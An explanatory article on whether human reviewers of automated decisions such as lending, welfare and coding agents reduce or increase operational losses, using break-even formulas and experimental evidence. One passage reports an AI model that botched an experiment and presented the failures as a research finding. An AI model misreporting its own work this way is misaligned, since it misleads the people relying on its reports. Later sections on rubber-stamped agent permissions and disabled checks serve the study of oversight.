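# Does Human Intervention in Automated Decisions Raise or Lower Operational Risk?

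## What are human intervention points, and what is operational risk?

An automated decision system takes in information about a case and produces a decision or recommendation without a person working through the case by hand. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, public agencies use them to sort applicants for support, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. Some use machine learning, and others follow fixed rules written by programmers. Few run entirely without people. Someone enters the data, someone approves or changes the result, and someone monitors the system and can switch it off. Each of these is a human intervention point, a place in an automated process where a person can supply, approve, change or stop something.

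Organisations put people at these points largely to avoid losses, but people make mistakes too, and those mistakes can cause losses. An organisation can measure whether a particular person prevents more loss than they cause, provided it is clear what counts as a loss.

### Operational risk

The standard definition of operational risk comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for bank capital. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The definition covers legal risk, including fines and private settlements, but not strategic or reputational risk. The Committee sorts the losses into seven categories by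 type of event.

| Event category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud or rule-breaking that involves at least one insider | Unauthorised transactions, embezzlement |
| External fraud | Fraud or theft by a third party | Forgery, hacking damage |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, and discrimination | Workers' compensation |
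| Clients, products and business practices | Failure to meet an obligation to clients, or a flaw in a product | Breach of privacy, model errors |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters and other events | Vandalism, terrorism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdown of systems | Hardware, software and telecommunications failures |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing of transactions, and disputes with counterparties and vendors | Data-entry errors, missed deadlines, misoperation of a model or system |

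A clerk's typing error and a software crash are therefore both operational losses, in different rows of the table. An organisation that has a person review a faulty system's output exchanges some exposure to one kind of operational loss for exposure to another, which lowers its operational risk only if the total exposure falls. The table also has no row for cases where a reviewer looked at a machine's mistake and let it pass, so a loss record sorted this way will not show directly how well review works.

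When a borrower defaults, the bank usually records the loss as credit risk, even if it approved the loan because of a mistyped income figure. Under the Basel rules, a loss already counted in the bank's credit-risk capital is excluded from its operational loss data. The mistyped figure is still an operational error, so assessing the value of a human reviewer in lending requires both credit and operational loss data.

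Risk managers distinguish between the frequency of losses, or how often they occur, and their severity, or how large each one is. Good management reduces both, according to the Basel Committee's guidance for banks, *Operational risk* (2026). A hundred losses of €500 every year and a single loss of €5 million every century both average €50,000 a year, but a lender can budget for the small losses, while the large one might close it. A person in the process can lower one of frequency and severity while raising the other. For example, a reviewer might catch dozens of small pricing mistakes every month but, once in ten years, approve an exposure that the lending limits should have stopped.

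For this reason, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) suggests that organisations plot the probability of harm against its severity when deciding how much human involvement a decision needs. The PDPC also lists other factors, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could act at all; in high-speed trading, for example, nobody could approve each order.

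Bank records capture rare large losses better than frequent small ones. A loss normally enters the data set only if it reaches €20,000, and national supervisors can raise that threshold to €100,000 for larger banks. Losses with a common root cause count as one event. Suppose a software fault makes a bank overpay a thousand customers by €100 each, and the bank cannot recover the money. The data set would include this as a single €100,000 loss, but it would omit a thousand unrelated typing errors that lost €100 each. A bank that replaced the software with clerks could therefore lose just as much while its recorded losses fell.

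### A loan application from input to outcome

An applicant wants to borrow €15,000, and a clerk enters her income, debts, job and address. This is the first point at which a person can affect the result. If the clerk types an extra zero in the income field, even a faultless model will score her on the wrong income. BIS rules require banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate capital to check the accuracy, completeness and appropriateness of the data that goes into a model.

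The system may then return a query because the payslip and the form show different incomes, and a person has to decide which is right. Automatically passing doubtful or costly cases to a person is called escalation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, recommends a check of this kind for welfare claims. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that a system with no explicit mechanism for handing over a case may carry on even when it registers high uncertainty.

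The system then scores the application and proposes to lend or refuse. At some lenders, a loan officer must approve the proposal before the lender pays out any money. The officer may also override it, which means replacing the system's decision or dismissing its warning. The BIS rules class altered inputs and excluded variables with overrides, because an officer who edits the income figure until the score comes out right has also changed the decision. The bank must identify who approves overrides and separately track how the overridden cases perform. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) mentions another way to intervene, handing the case to somebody else.

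Another employee can monitor all the applications together. If approvals double overnight, that employee can halt the system or restrict it to certain kinds of cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening, and monitoring again. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single report, while a clinical lead suspends the tool for every condition where it has made errors.

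Finally, months later, an analyst compares the scores with actual repayments, finds that the model has drifted, and has it retrained. A compliance officer checks the same files against the law. These reviews protect the bank's later loans but come too late to protect the €15,000.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe these positions with the metaphor of a loop, which they use loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead distinguishes them by cause and effect, based on what happens if the person does nothing. When a human is in the loop, no decision takes effect until that person acts. When a human is on the loop, the system makes decisions by itself, and the person can step in to change or prevent them. For example, a loan officer is in the loop if the computer lends only after the officer approves. If the computer lends unless the officer vetoes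 the loan within ten minutes, the officer is on the loop, although the screen may look almost the same.

When the person is absent or overloaded, a gate leaves applications undecided, while a switch lets loans go through without anyone looking at them.

A review can take place hours after a decision and still be in time to change it, for example if a bank holds the day's decisions until an evening review. One person can also hold several positions at once, as Baum and Laux show with a self-driving car. The driver is in the loop if they have to confirm every lane change, and on the loop if they can change a route that the car has picked. They cannot correct emergency braking because it is over too quickly.

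"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance without handling individual cases. The PDPC uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" interchangeably for a supervisor who can take control or adjust the settings when something unexpected happens. It reserves "out of the loop" for systems that nobody can override. The first, narrower sense of "over the loop" is more useful for analysing risk because it distinguishes a manager who caps automatic approvals at €20,000 and reads the monthly default figures from an operator who can stop the system while it runs.

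*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the drawbacks of each position. Approving every case gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp decisions as volumes rise. Monitoring depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. Aggregate review can handle any volume, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late.

### Authority to override and the ability to use it

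Some people at intervention points have the authority to overrule the system, while others may only observe and report. In an article for the privacy association IAPP, Orrie Dinstein of Marsh McLennan and Jaymin Kim of Marsh, its insurance broking business, argue that organisations should decide which role they want before they assign anyone. Someone with formal authority to overrule the system may still be unable to use it.

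From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups with a scoring system that used 24 pieces of data about each person. The group determined what help that person could apply for. Clerks could override the computer's result, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to Jedrzej Niklas in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This was mostly because they had no time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that training was poor, guidelines on when to override were unclear, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

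An override rate of 1% proves little by itself, since clerks will also leave a good system alone if they agree with it. That explanation looks weak in Poland, where 44% of job centres in the government's own evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. Staff also worked around it without openly correcting it, so the official count of overrides misses some of what they did, which may have helped or done harm.

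Permission, then, is only one ingredient. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for a person to be an effective overseer:

- causal power, meaning a way to change the outcome;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and deal with it;
- self-control, which Faas and colleagues explain by its absence in someone who is exhausted or drunk;
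- fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly.

A loan officer with an override button and ninety seconds per file can change a decision (causal power) but can learn very little about it (epistemic access). An officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed may lack the right intentions.

Where approval is a formality, the system is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that could show whether approval is more than a formality, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice deliberately wrong proposals in a test where the proposals cannot take effect. Each figure needs interpretation, because a fast approval may just mean the case was easy. The test with deliberate errors is the most informative, because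 the examiner knows the right answer in advance.

### Two kinds of error, and the comparison that matters

A reviewed decision can go wrong in two ways. The reviewer can let the machine's mistake through, or change a correct decision to a wrong one, which is a false override. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory. On that view, a reviewer who intervenes on slight suspicion will catch more of the machine's errors, but also spoil more of its correct decisions, than one who waits for strong evidence. Reducing both kinds of error takes better information or more skill.

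The evidence in lending is also lopsided. The bank sees the default when an officer approves a bad loan, but it may never learn that an applicant the officer wrongly refused would have repaid, because she goes elsewhere.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 of them wrong. An officer corrects 30 of the 50, a detection rate of 60%, and spoils 19 of the 950 correct decisions. That leaves 39 errors, fewer than before. Had the officer spoiled 38, there would be 58 errors, and the bank would have done better without the review. (A break-even formula extends this count to errors of unequal cost.)

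The example compares the same process with and without the officer. Debates about automation often compare the judgement of people and machines instead, but that does not determine whether adding the officer improves the result. An officer whose own decisions would be worse than the model's can still improve the result by using information the model lacks. The BIS rules recognise that mechanical scoring may avoid some of the idiosyncratic errors of human judgement, but that it generally uses only a subset of the available information, which also causes errors. Even an officer with better judgement than the model adds nothing by accepting its answers unread. Gaube and colleagues accordingly judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and in its most demanding form they expect it to reduce the risks that human intervention itself introduces. Risk engineers ask a related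 question, which is whether the person starts accident sequences, stops them, or does both.

Keeping the rest of the process the same is difficult. The EDPS warns that organisations that rely on human checks may put off testing and improving the system itself. A lender might then release a weak model because an officer will be checking it. The officer looks valuable compared with that model running alone, but may look like an expensive substitute for testing compared with the better model the lender would otherwise have had to build.

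## When does adding a human reviewer lower expected losses?

A reviewer lowers expected losses when the errors they correct would have cost more than the errors they introduce plus the review itself. An organisation can check this with six quantities:

- e is the machine's error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong.
- d is the detection rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
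- f is the false-override rate, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.
- L1 is the average loss from a machine error that nobody corrects.
- L2 is the average loss from a false override.
- c is the cost of reviewing one case, including the cost of delay.

The machine gets an average case wrong with probability e, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability d, so review prevents an expected loss of e·d·L1 per case. The machine gets the case right with probability 1 − e, and the reviewer then spoils it with probability f, which adds an expected loss of (1 − e)·f·L2. The organisation also pays c for every case, whatever the reviewer decides. Review therefore pays when:

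e·d·L1 > (1 − e)·f·L2 + c

Errors that the reviewer misses do not appear in the condition, because they would cause the same loss without a reviewer.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a rule for when a person should check the fields that software reads from invoices and bank statements. Let q be the probability that the software read a field correctly, r the probability that the field is wrong after a person has checked it, L the loss from a wrong field, and c the cost of a check. Accepting the field unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − q)·L, and checking it has an expected cost of r·L + c, so checking is better only if q < 1 − r − c/L. If r is 4%, a check costs €2 and a wrong field costs €100, a person should check only the fields with q below 94%.

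r combines errors the reviewer missed with errors the reviewer added. Lonkar recommends recording the two separately, along with corrected errors and ambiguous cases that the reviewer passed on. An organisation that knows the right answers can then calculate d from the corrected and missed errors, and f from the added errors.

### The same reviewer with a better or worse machine

Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 5% checks them all. These rates are illustrative, since detection differs between tasks and people. The reviewer corrects 300 of the 500 errors but reverses 475 of the 9,500 correct decisions, so total errors rise from 500 to 675. Errors rise because the false-override rate applies to 19 times as many decisions as the detection rate.

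A reviewer can lower losses even while increasing the number of errors, if the errors they catch are more expensive than the ones they introduce. If review costs nothing, it lowers losses when a missed error costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a false override (475 false overrides divided by 300 caught errors). That is plausible in lending, where a bad loan can lose the principal and a wrongly refused one loses only the profit on it. Say a missed error costs €1,000 and a false override €400. The reviewer then prevents €300,000 of losses and causes €190,000. The difference is €110,000, so review lowers total losses if it costs less than €11 per decision.

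The result changes with the machine's error rate, even though the reviewer stays the same.

| Machine error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors with review | Cost of a missed error, relative to a false override, at which free review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.33 times |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 475 | 675 | 1.6 times |
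| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 535 | 8.25 times |

Solving the condition for e gives the error rate at which review breaks even, (f·L2 + c) / (d·L1 + f·L2). If review is free, this rate is 7.7% for this reviewer when both kinds of error cost the same, and 3.2% with the losses of €1,000 and €400. If a lender hired the reviewer when its model was wrong 20% of the time and has since cut that rate to 1%, the reviewer may now be adding more errors than they correct.

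The number of overrides does not show whether a reviewer lowers expected losses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since someone who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing it. In the 5% example, only 39% of the reviewer's 775 overrides are right. An override lowers expected losses only if its chance of being right exceeds L2 / (L1 + L2). This threshold is 50% when the two losses are equal and 29% when L1 is €1,000 and L2 is €400.

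### How often machines err on real work

Realistic values of e vary widely, and they depend on what counts as one decision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Counted by requirement, that is an error rate of 35%. Counted by task it is close to 100%, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of them. In November 2026 Epoch published results that included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

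Results are similar for programming on private company code. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best of eight configurations, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, resolved 38.8% of its attempts, an error rate of about 61%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so the figure is rough.

When error rates are this high, a reviewer has few correct results to spoil, so the main question is whether checking and repairing the output costs less than doing the job by hand. Some errors are also hard to find. In one Epoch task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models under test. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily miss the mistake. By contrast, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first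 time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

None of this gives an error rate for a loan model, which chooses between two or three outcomes using structured data, so a lender has to measure the error rate of its own model.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

A model's error rate can be high on some cases and low on others. If the model with 500 errors in 10,000 decisions escalates only the 1,000 cases where its confidence scores are lowest, and these contain 300 of the errors, the error rate among them is 30%. The same reviewer corrects 180 of those errors and changes 35 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 355 errors in total. That is fewer than the 500 without review or the 675 with full review, and the reviewer reads a tenth as many files as under full review.

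The gain comes from leaving the other 9,000 cases alone. They contain only 200 errors, and reviewing them would correct 120 but introduce 440 new ones. However, even a perfect reviewer of the escalated cases would leave those 200 errors in place. The benefit also depends on errors being more common where the model is uncertain, which trials of escalation can test. If the lender instead picked 1,000 cases at random for review, they would contain about 50 errors, and reviewing them would raise total errors slightly, to about 518.

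When the stakes differ between cases, uncertainty alone is a poor basis for choosing which ones to escalate. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) compares the expected cost of each automatic decision with the cost of review, including the reviewer's own mistakes. If a team can review only k cases, it should take the k cases with the largest expected saving, and stop early if the saving falls to zero. A case with a 10% chance of losing €50,000 therefore takes priority over one with a 50% chance of losing €500. Each additional case is expected to save no more than the one before, so the return on hiring more reviewers diminishes.

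Escalating cases to a person is also worthwhile only if a review costs no more than a certain amount. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives such a limit for systems that list every outcome they cannot rule out and pass a case to a person unless exactly one outcome remains. Above that limit, the organisation does better by letting the machine decide every case with a well-chosen cut-off.

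Reviewers who fail to correct errors reduce the benefit of review, even when most of the cases flagged for them contain real errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI flagging of payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, assuming that 80% of flags were real errors. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors they saw, and 21 when they corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised these figures to 24 and 27, because people could then find errors that the AI had not flagged.

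### Signal detection: how suspicious should a reviewer be?

The examples so far hold d and f fixed, but both rise when a reviewer becomes more suspicious. In signal detection theory, the criterion is the amount of evidence a person wants before acting, and sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse how people in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms respond to automatic alarms. The alarm and the person are both detectors, and their joint performance depends on how they are combined. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation*, a study of aircraft conflict alerts, traces research on such pairs back to Pollack and Madans in 1964. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory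 to people who check an AI's work. The best criterion for these reviewers depends on the losses and on how rare errors are.

In the standard form of the theory, a reviewer should override the machine when the evidence is at least ((1 − e)/e)·(L2/L1) times as likely to appear if the machine is wrong as if it is right. Here e is the machine's error rate, L1 is the loss from letting a wrong decision stand, and L2 is the loss from overriding a correct one. With equal losses, the required ratio is 4 for a machine that errs 20% of the time, 19 at 5%, and 99 at 1%. A machine with a 5% error rate makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the evidence must be 19 times as likely to appear if the machine is wrong before an error is as likely as not.

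Textbooks usually assume that the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right decisions and one for wrong ones. On that assumption, a reviewer who detects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct decisions is overriding whenever the evidence is at least about 3.7 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. That threshold is nearly ideal for a machine that errs 20% of the time but far too low for one that errs 5% of the time. If the same reviewer raised the threshold to 19 for the second machine, they would detect only 27% of the errors but wrongly override just 0.6% of the correct decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, they would correct 137 errors and create 59, leaving 422 errors instead of the 675 left under the lower threshold.

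When the machine's error rate is 1%, a reviewer using the ideal criterion corrects 7 errors and creates 4. A reviewer who adjusts their criterion perfectly never makes the expected result worse, apart from the cost of their time, but contributes almost nothing once the machine is good enough. To adjust it perfectly, the reviewer needs to know the machine's error rate, which many organisations do not measure.

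*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best human response uses one criterion when the system raises an alert and a stricter one when it does not. In the escalation example with equal losses, the reviewer should override an escalated decision when the evidence against it reaches about 2.3 to 1, but should require 44 to 1 to override any other.

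Accuracy figures can hide a badly placed criterion, meaning that a reviewer demands too much or too little evidence before acting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two forensic analysts who use different AI tools to search thousands of files for suspects. Each tool's design may shift how much evidence its user demands, and comparing the analysts' accuracy would not reveal the shift. In the lending example, one reviewer might correct 300 of the 500 original errors and create 475 new ones, while another corrects 100 and creates 275. Both leave 675 errors. If a missed error costs €1,000 and a false override €100, the first reviewer's errors cost €247,500 and the second's €427,500.

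The organisation also has to decide what the reviewer should look for. Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and someone who is good at spotting wrong figures may be poor at spotting discrimination.

### Broken legs: facts the model lacks

The best-known example of a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg this Friday will predict that he stays at home. A loan officer likewise has reason to override a model that uses last month's data if she learns that an applicant's employer closed this morning.

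Such cases matter because people rarely beat statistical rules when both have the same information. Recht describes two reviews of the research. In one, which covered 136 predictions, mechanical methods were clearly better in 46%, roughly equal in 48%, and clearly worse in less than 6%. The other covered 48 predictions and favoured statistical methods in 52% and clinicians in 10%. Recht argues that this follows almost by definition, because if both use the same data, the future resembles the past and predictions are judged by their average score, then the best possible predictor is a statistical rule, which a person can at most match.

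These studies mostly compare a person with a formula, rather than testing whether adding a person improves the formula. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that a person may improve even a very sophisticated algorithm if they have information missing from its data.

Extra information is not enough, though. Grove and Meehl reported in 1996 that statistical methods had equalled or beaten clinicians in about 20 early comparisons, even though the clinicians had additional information in several of them. A likely reason is that people too often see grounds for departing from the statistical prediction. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, as quoted on CogSci Summaries, a site of reading notes, found that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

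Suppose the loan officer has a fact the model lacks in 150 of the 10,000 cases, and the model is wrong in 120 of those. Overriding all 150 corrects 120 errors and creates 30, which cuts total errors from 500 to 410. Now suppose she also overrides 450 ordinary cases that she takes for exceptions, where the model is wrong only about 4% of the time. She corrects 17 more errors but reverses 433 correct decisions, and total errors rise to 826. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice something a table could not include, but wanted the clinician's record on such guesses scored like any other prediction. A lender can do this by having officers write down the missing fact before each override and later checking the outcomes it can observe.

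### Rare large losses and repeated errors

The break-even condition uses average losses, and one exceptional case can reverse the result. Suppose missed errors and false overrides each cost €400, except that one of the model's 500 errors is a loan that will lose €1 million. Leaving that loan aside, review loses €70,000. A 60% chance of catching it is worth €600,000, which makes review worthwhile. A 5% chance is worth only €50,000, so review still loses €20,000. A detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to the reviewer's chance of catching the large loan, which may be harder to recognise as a mistake, or easier because everyone reads the files for large loans more carefully.

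Lonkar therefore proposes separate limits for errors in critical fields, such as amounts and account identifiers, so that a good overall average cannot make up for failures there. Even if a system makes no critical errors in 1,000 independent test cases, its true rate could still be about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 30 in every 10,000 decisions. A lender that could be bankrupted by a single loss may also reasonably pay for review that costs more than it saves on average, as it does for insurance.

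The condition gives the right average but the wrong range of outcomes when one software fault causes many identical errors. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors come from an update that misreads foreign incomes. At a 60% detection rate, the reviewer would catch about 180 of them on average. But the reviewer may recognise the problem and catch nearly all of them, or find the wrong figures plausible every time and catch none.

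Even a weak reviewer can be valuable when a system repeats the same fault. If the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of recognising the fault each time it appears, they will on average first spot it at the tenth case. If they can only correct individual files, they will fix about 30 of the 300, but if they can halt the system, they will stop the fault after about nine bad decisions. Reviewers can repeat errors too, for example by misunderstanding a lending rule and wrongly refusing every applicant it applies to.

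### Shared blind spots and second reviewers

A reviewer adds least when the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer detects 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, and the model's 500 errors are split evenly between the two, for an average detection rate of 60%. A new version of the model then eliminates the obvious errors. The error rate falls to 2.5%, but the detection rate falls to 30%, so the reviewer corrects 75 errors and creates about 488. Even if the review itself is free, it now breaks even only if a missed error costs 6.5 times as much as a false override. Using the old detection rate would give a ratio of 3.25.

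A reviewer who reads the same evidence as the machine, in the same order, may also make the same errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using the AI model Claude to annotate each record. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study covers only machines checking machines, and only runs that failed, so it cannot show how often a check works. It does suggest that putting contrary evidence in the file is not enough to ensure that a reviewer acts on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that human reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that organisations measure how often the two disagree.

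A second reviewer raises the same problem of independence. Two reviewers who each detect 60% of errors would together detect 84% if they worked independently, or 420 of the 500. If the second properly reads only a quarter of the files that the first has approved, they detect 66%, or 330. If the second just trusts the first, they still detect only 300, and the lender pays for two reviews.

Even a fully independent second reviewer does not guarantee fewer errors, because that reviewer can also overturn correct decisions. If either reviewer can override alone, they create about 926 errors, and the total reaches 1,006. If an override requires both to agree independently, they correct only 180 errors but create only 24, and the total falls to 344. If the second reviewer always approves the first's decision, the total under that same rule returns to 675.

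## How often do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The examples so far assumed a reviewer who corrects 60% of the machine's errors. In experiments, the rate ranges from below 10% to about 75%, depending on the task and what the reviewer can see.

### People and AI together, on average

The largest collection of experiments compares overall performance and does not count caught errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents find the papers and extract the data, and the analysis is updated as new papers appear. In the October 2026 run, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

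The measure g is the difference between two average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people working alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI average about 65. A g of −0.35 means that people with AI score 3.5 points below the better of the two working alone. Dividing by the spread lets researchers combine results for speed, accuracy and quality on one scale, but a lender may value a gain in speed very differently from a gain in accuracy.

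The −0.35 figure is more relevant to an organisation that already has the machine and is deciding whether to add a person, but it is imperfect because the better partner was sometimes the person.

Results also varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. An estimated 93% to 94% of that variation (a statistic called I²) reflects real differences rather than chance, so a lender can't treat −0.35 as a forecast for its own loan officers. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that they included only peer-reviewed papers in English, that the few experiments that tested the AI alone may be unusual, and that small studies may have inflated the 0.53. The AI agents may also have missed or misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

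This result repeats an earlier one from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of those experiments predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers. The 2026 analysis excludes simple classifiers and shares almost no studies with the older one, so weak AI is no longer a good explanation for the shortfall.

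The 2024 analysis also separated the results by whether the person or the AI was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both where the person was better (g = 0.46). One set of experiments showed this contrast between two tasks with the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own accuracy. People identifying birds improved from 81% alone to 90% with the AI.

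The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks. When people were involved, errors rose by four per 100 for the hotel reviews and fell by 17 per 100 for the birds, so people corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

### Reviewers given wrong or biased recommendations

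*Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, describes their 2021 experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, and could get a recommended score from a statistical model or from other people. Those who could adjust the recommendations were least likely to change the ones with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Adjusting the model's recommendations made the predictions slightly less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

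The students may have had little chance of doing better, because a profile that misled the model would have misled them too. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well reviewers with their own sources of information would do.

Reviewers may also go along with a flaw they know about. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people using the generic AI that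 relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those people still followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair AI's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

The incentives help explain this. The professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and the generic model was more accurate than the fair one on the study's data (92% against 85% for loans). In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Germans also tended to favour German applicants, and Italians favoured Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance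 and possible biases.

### Hidden defects in an AI agent's code

Programming allows a cleaner measurement because researchers can plant a defect and see whether anyone fixes it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a hidden defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

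Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how confident they are would therefore do little to help an organisation identify missed defects.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants aimed a check at a specific requirement in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Most misses therefore happened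 because participants had not tested the part that was wrong.

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall 39% depends on which defects the researchers planted. Participants also had more reason to check the agent than people do in most real work, because two thirds of the tasks started from faulty code.

### How often users approve what AI agents ask to do

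Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or delete a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

The approval rate limits how many harmful requests users can have caught. Users who approve 97% of requests refuse 30 in every 1,000. If 100 of the 1,000 were harmful, the users stopped at most 30% of them. If only 10 were harmful, they could have stopped anywhere from none to all of them.

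The approval rate also leaves out the requests that nobody saw. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. This increase could reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work going.

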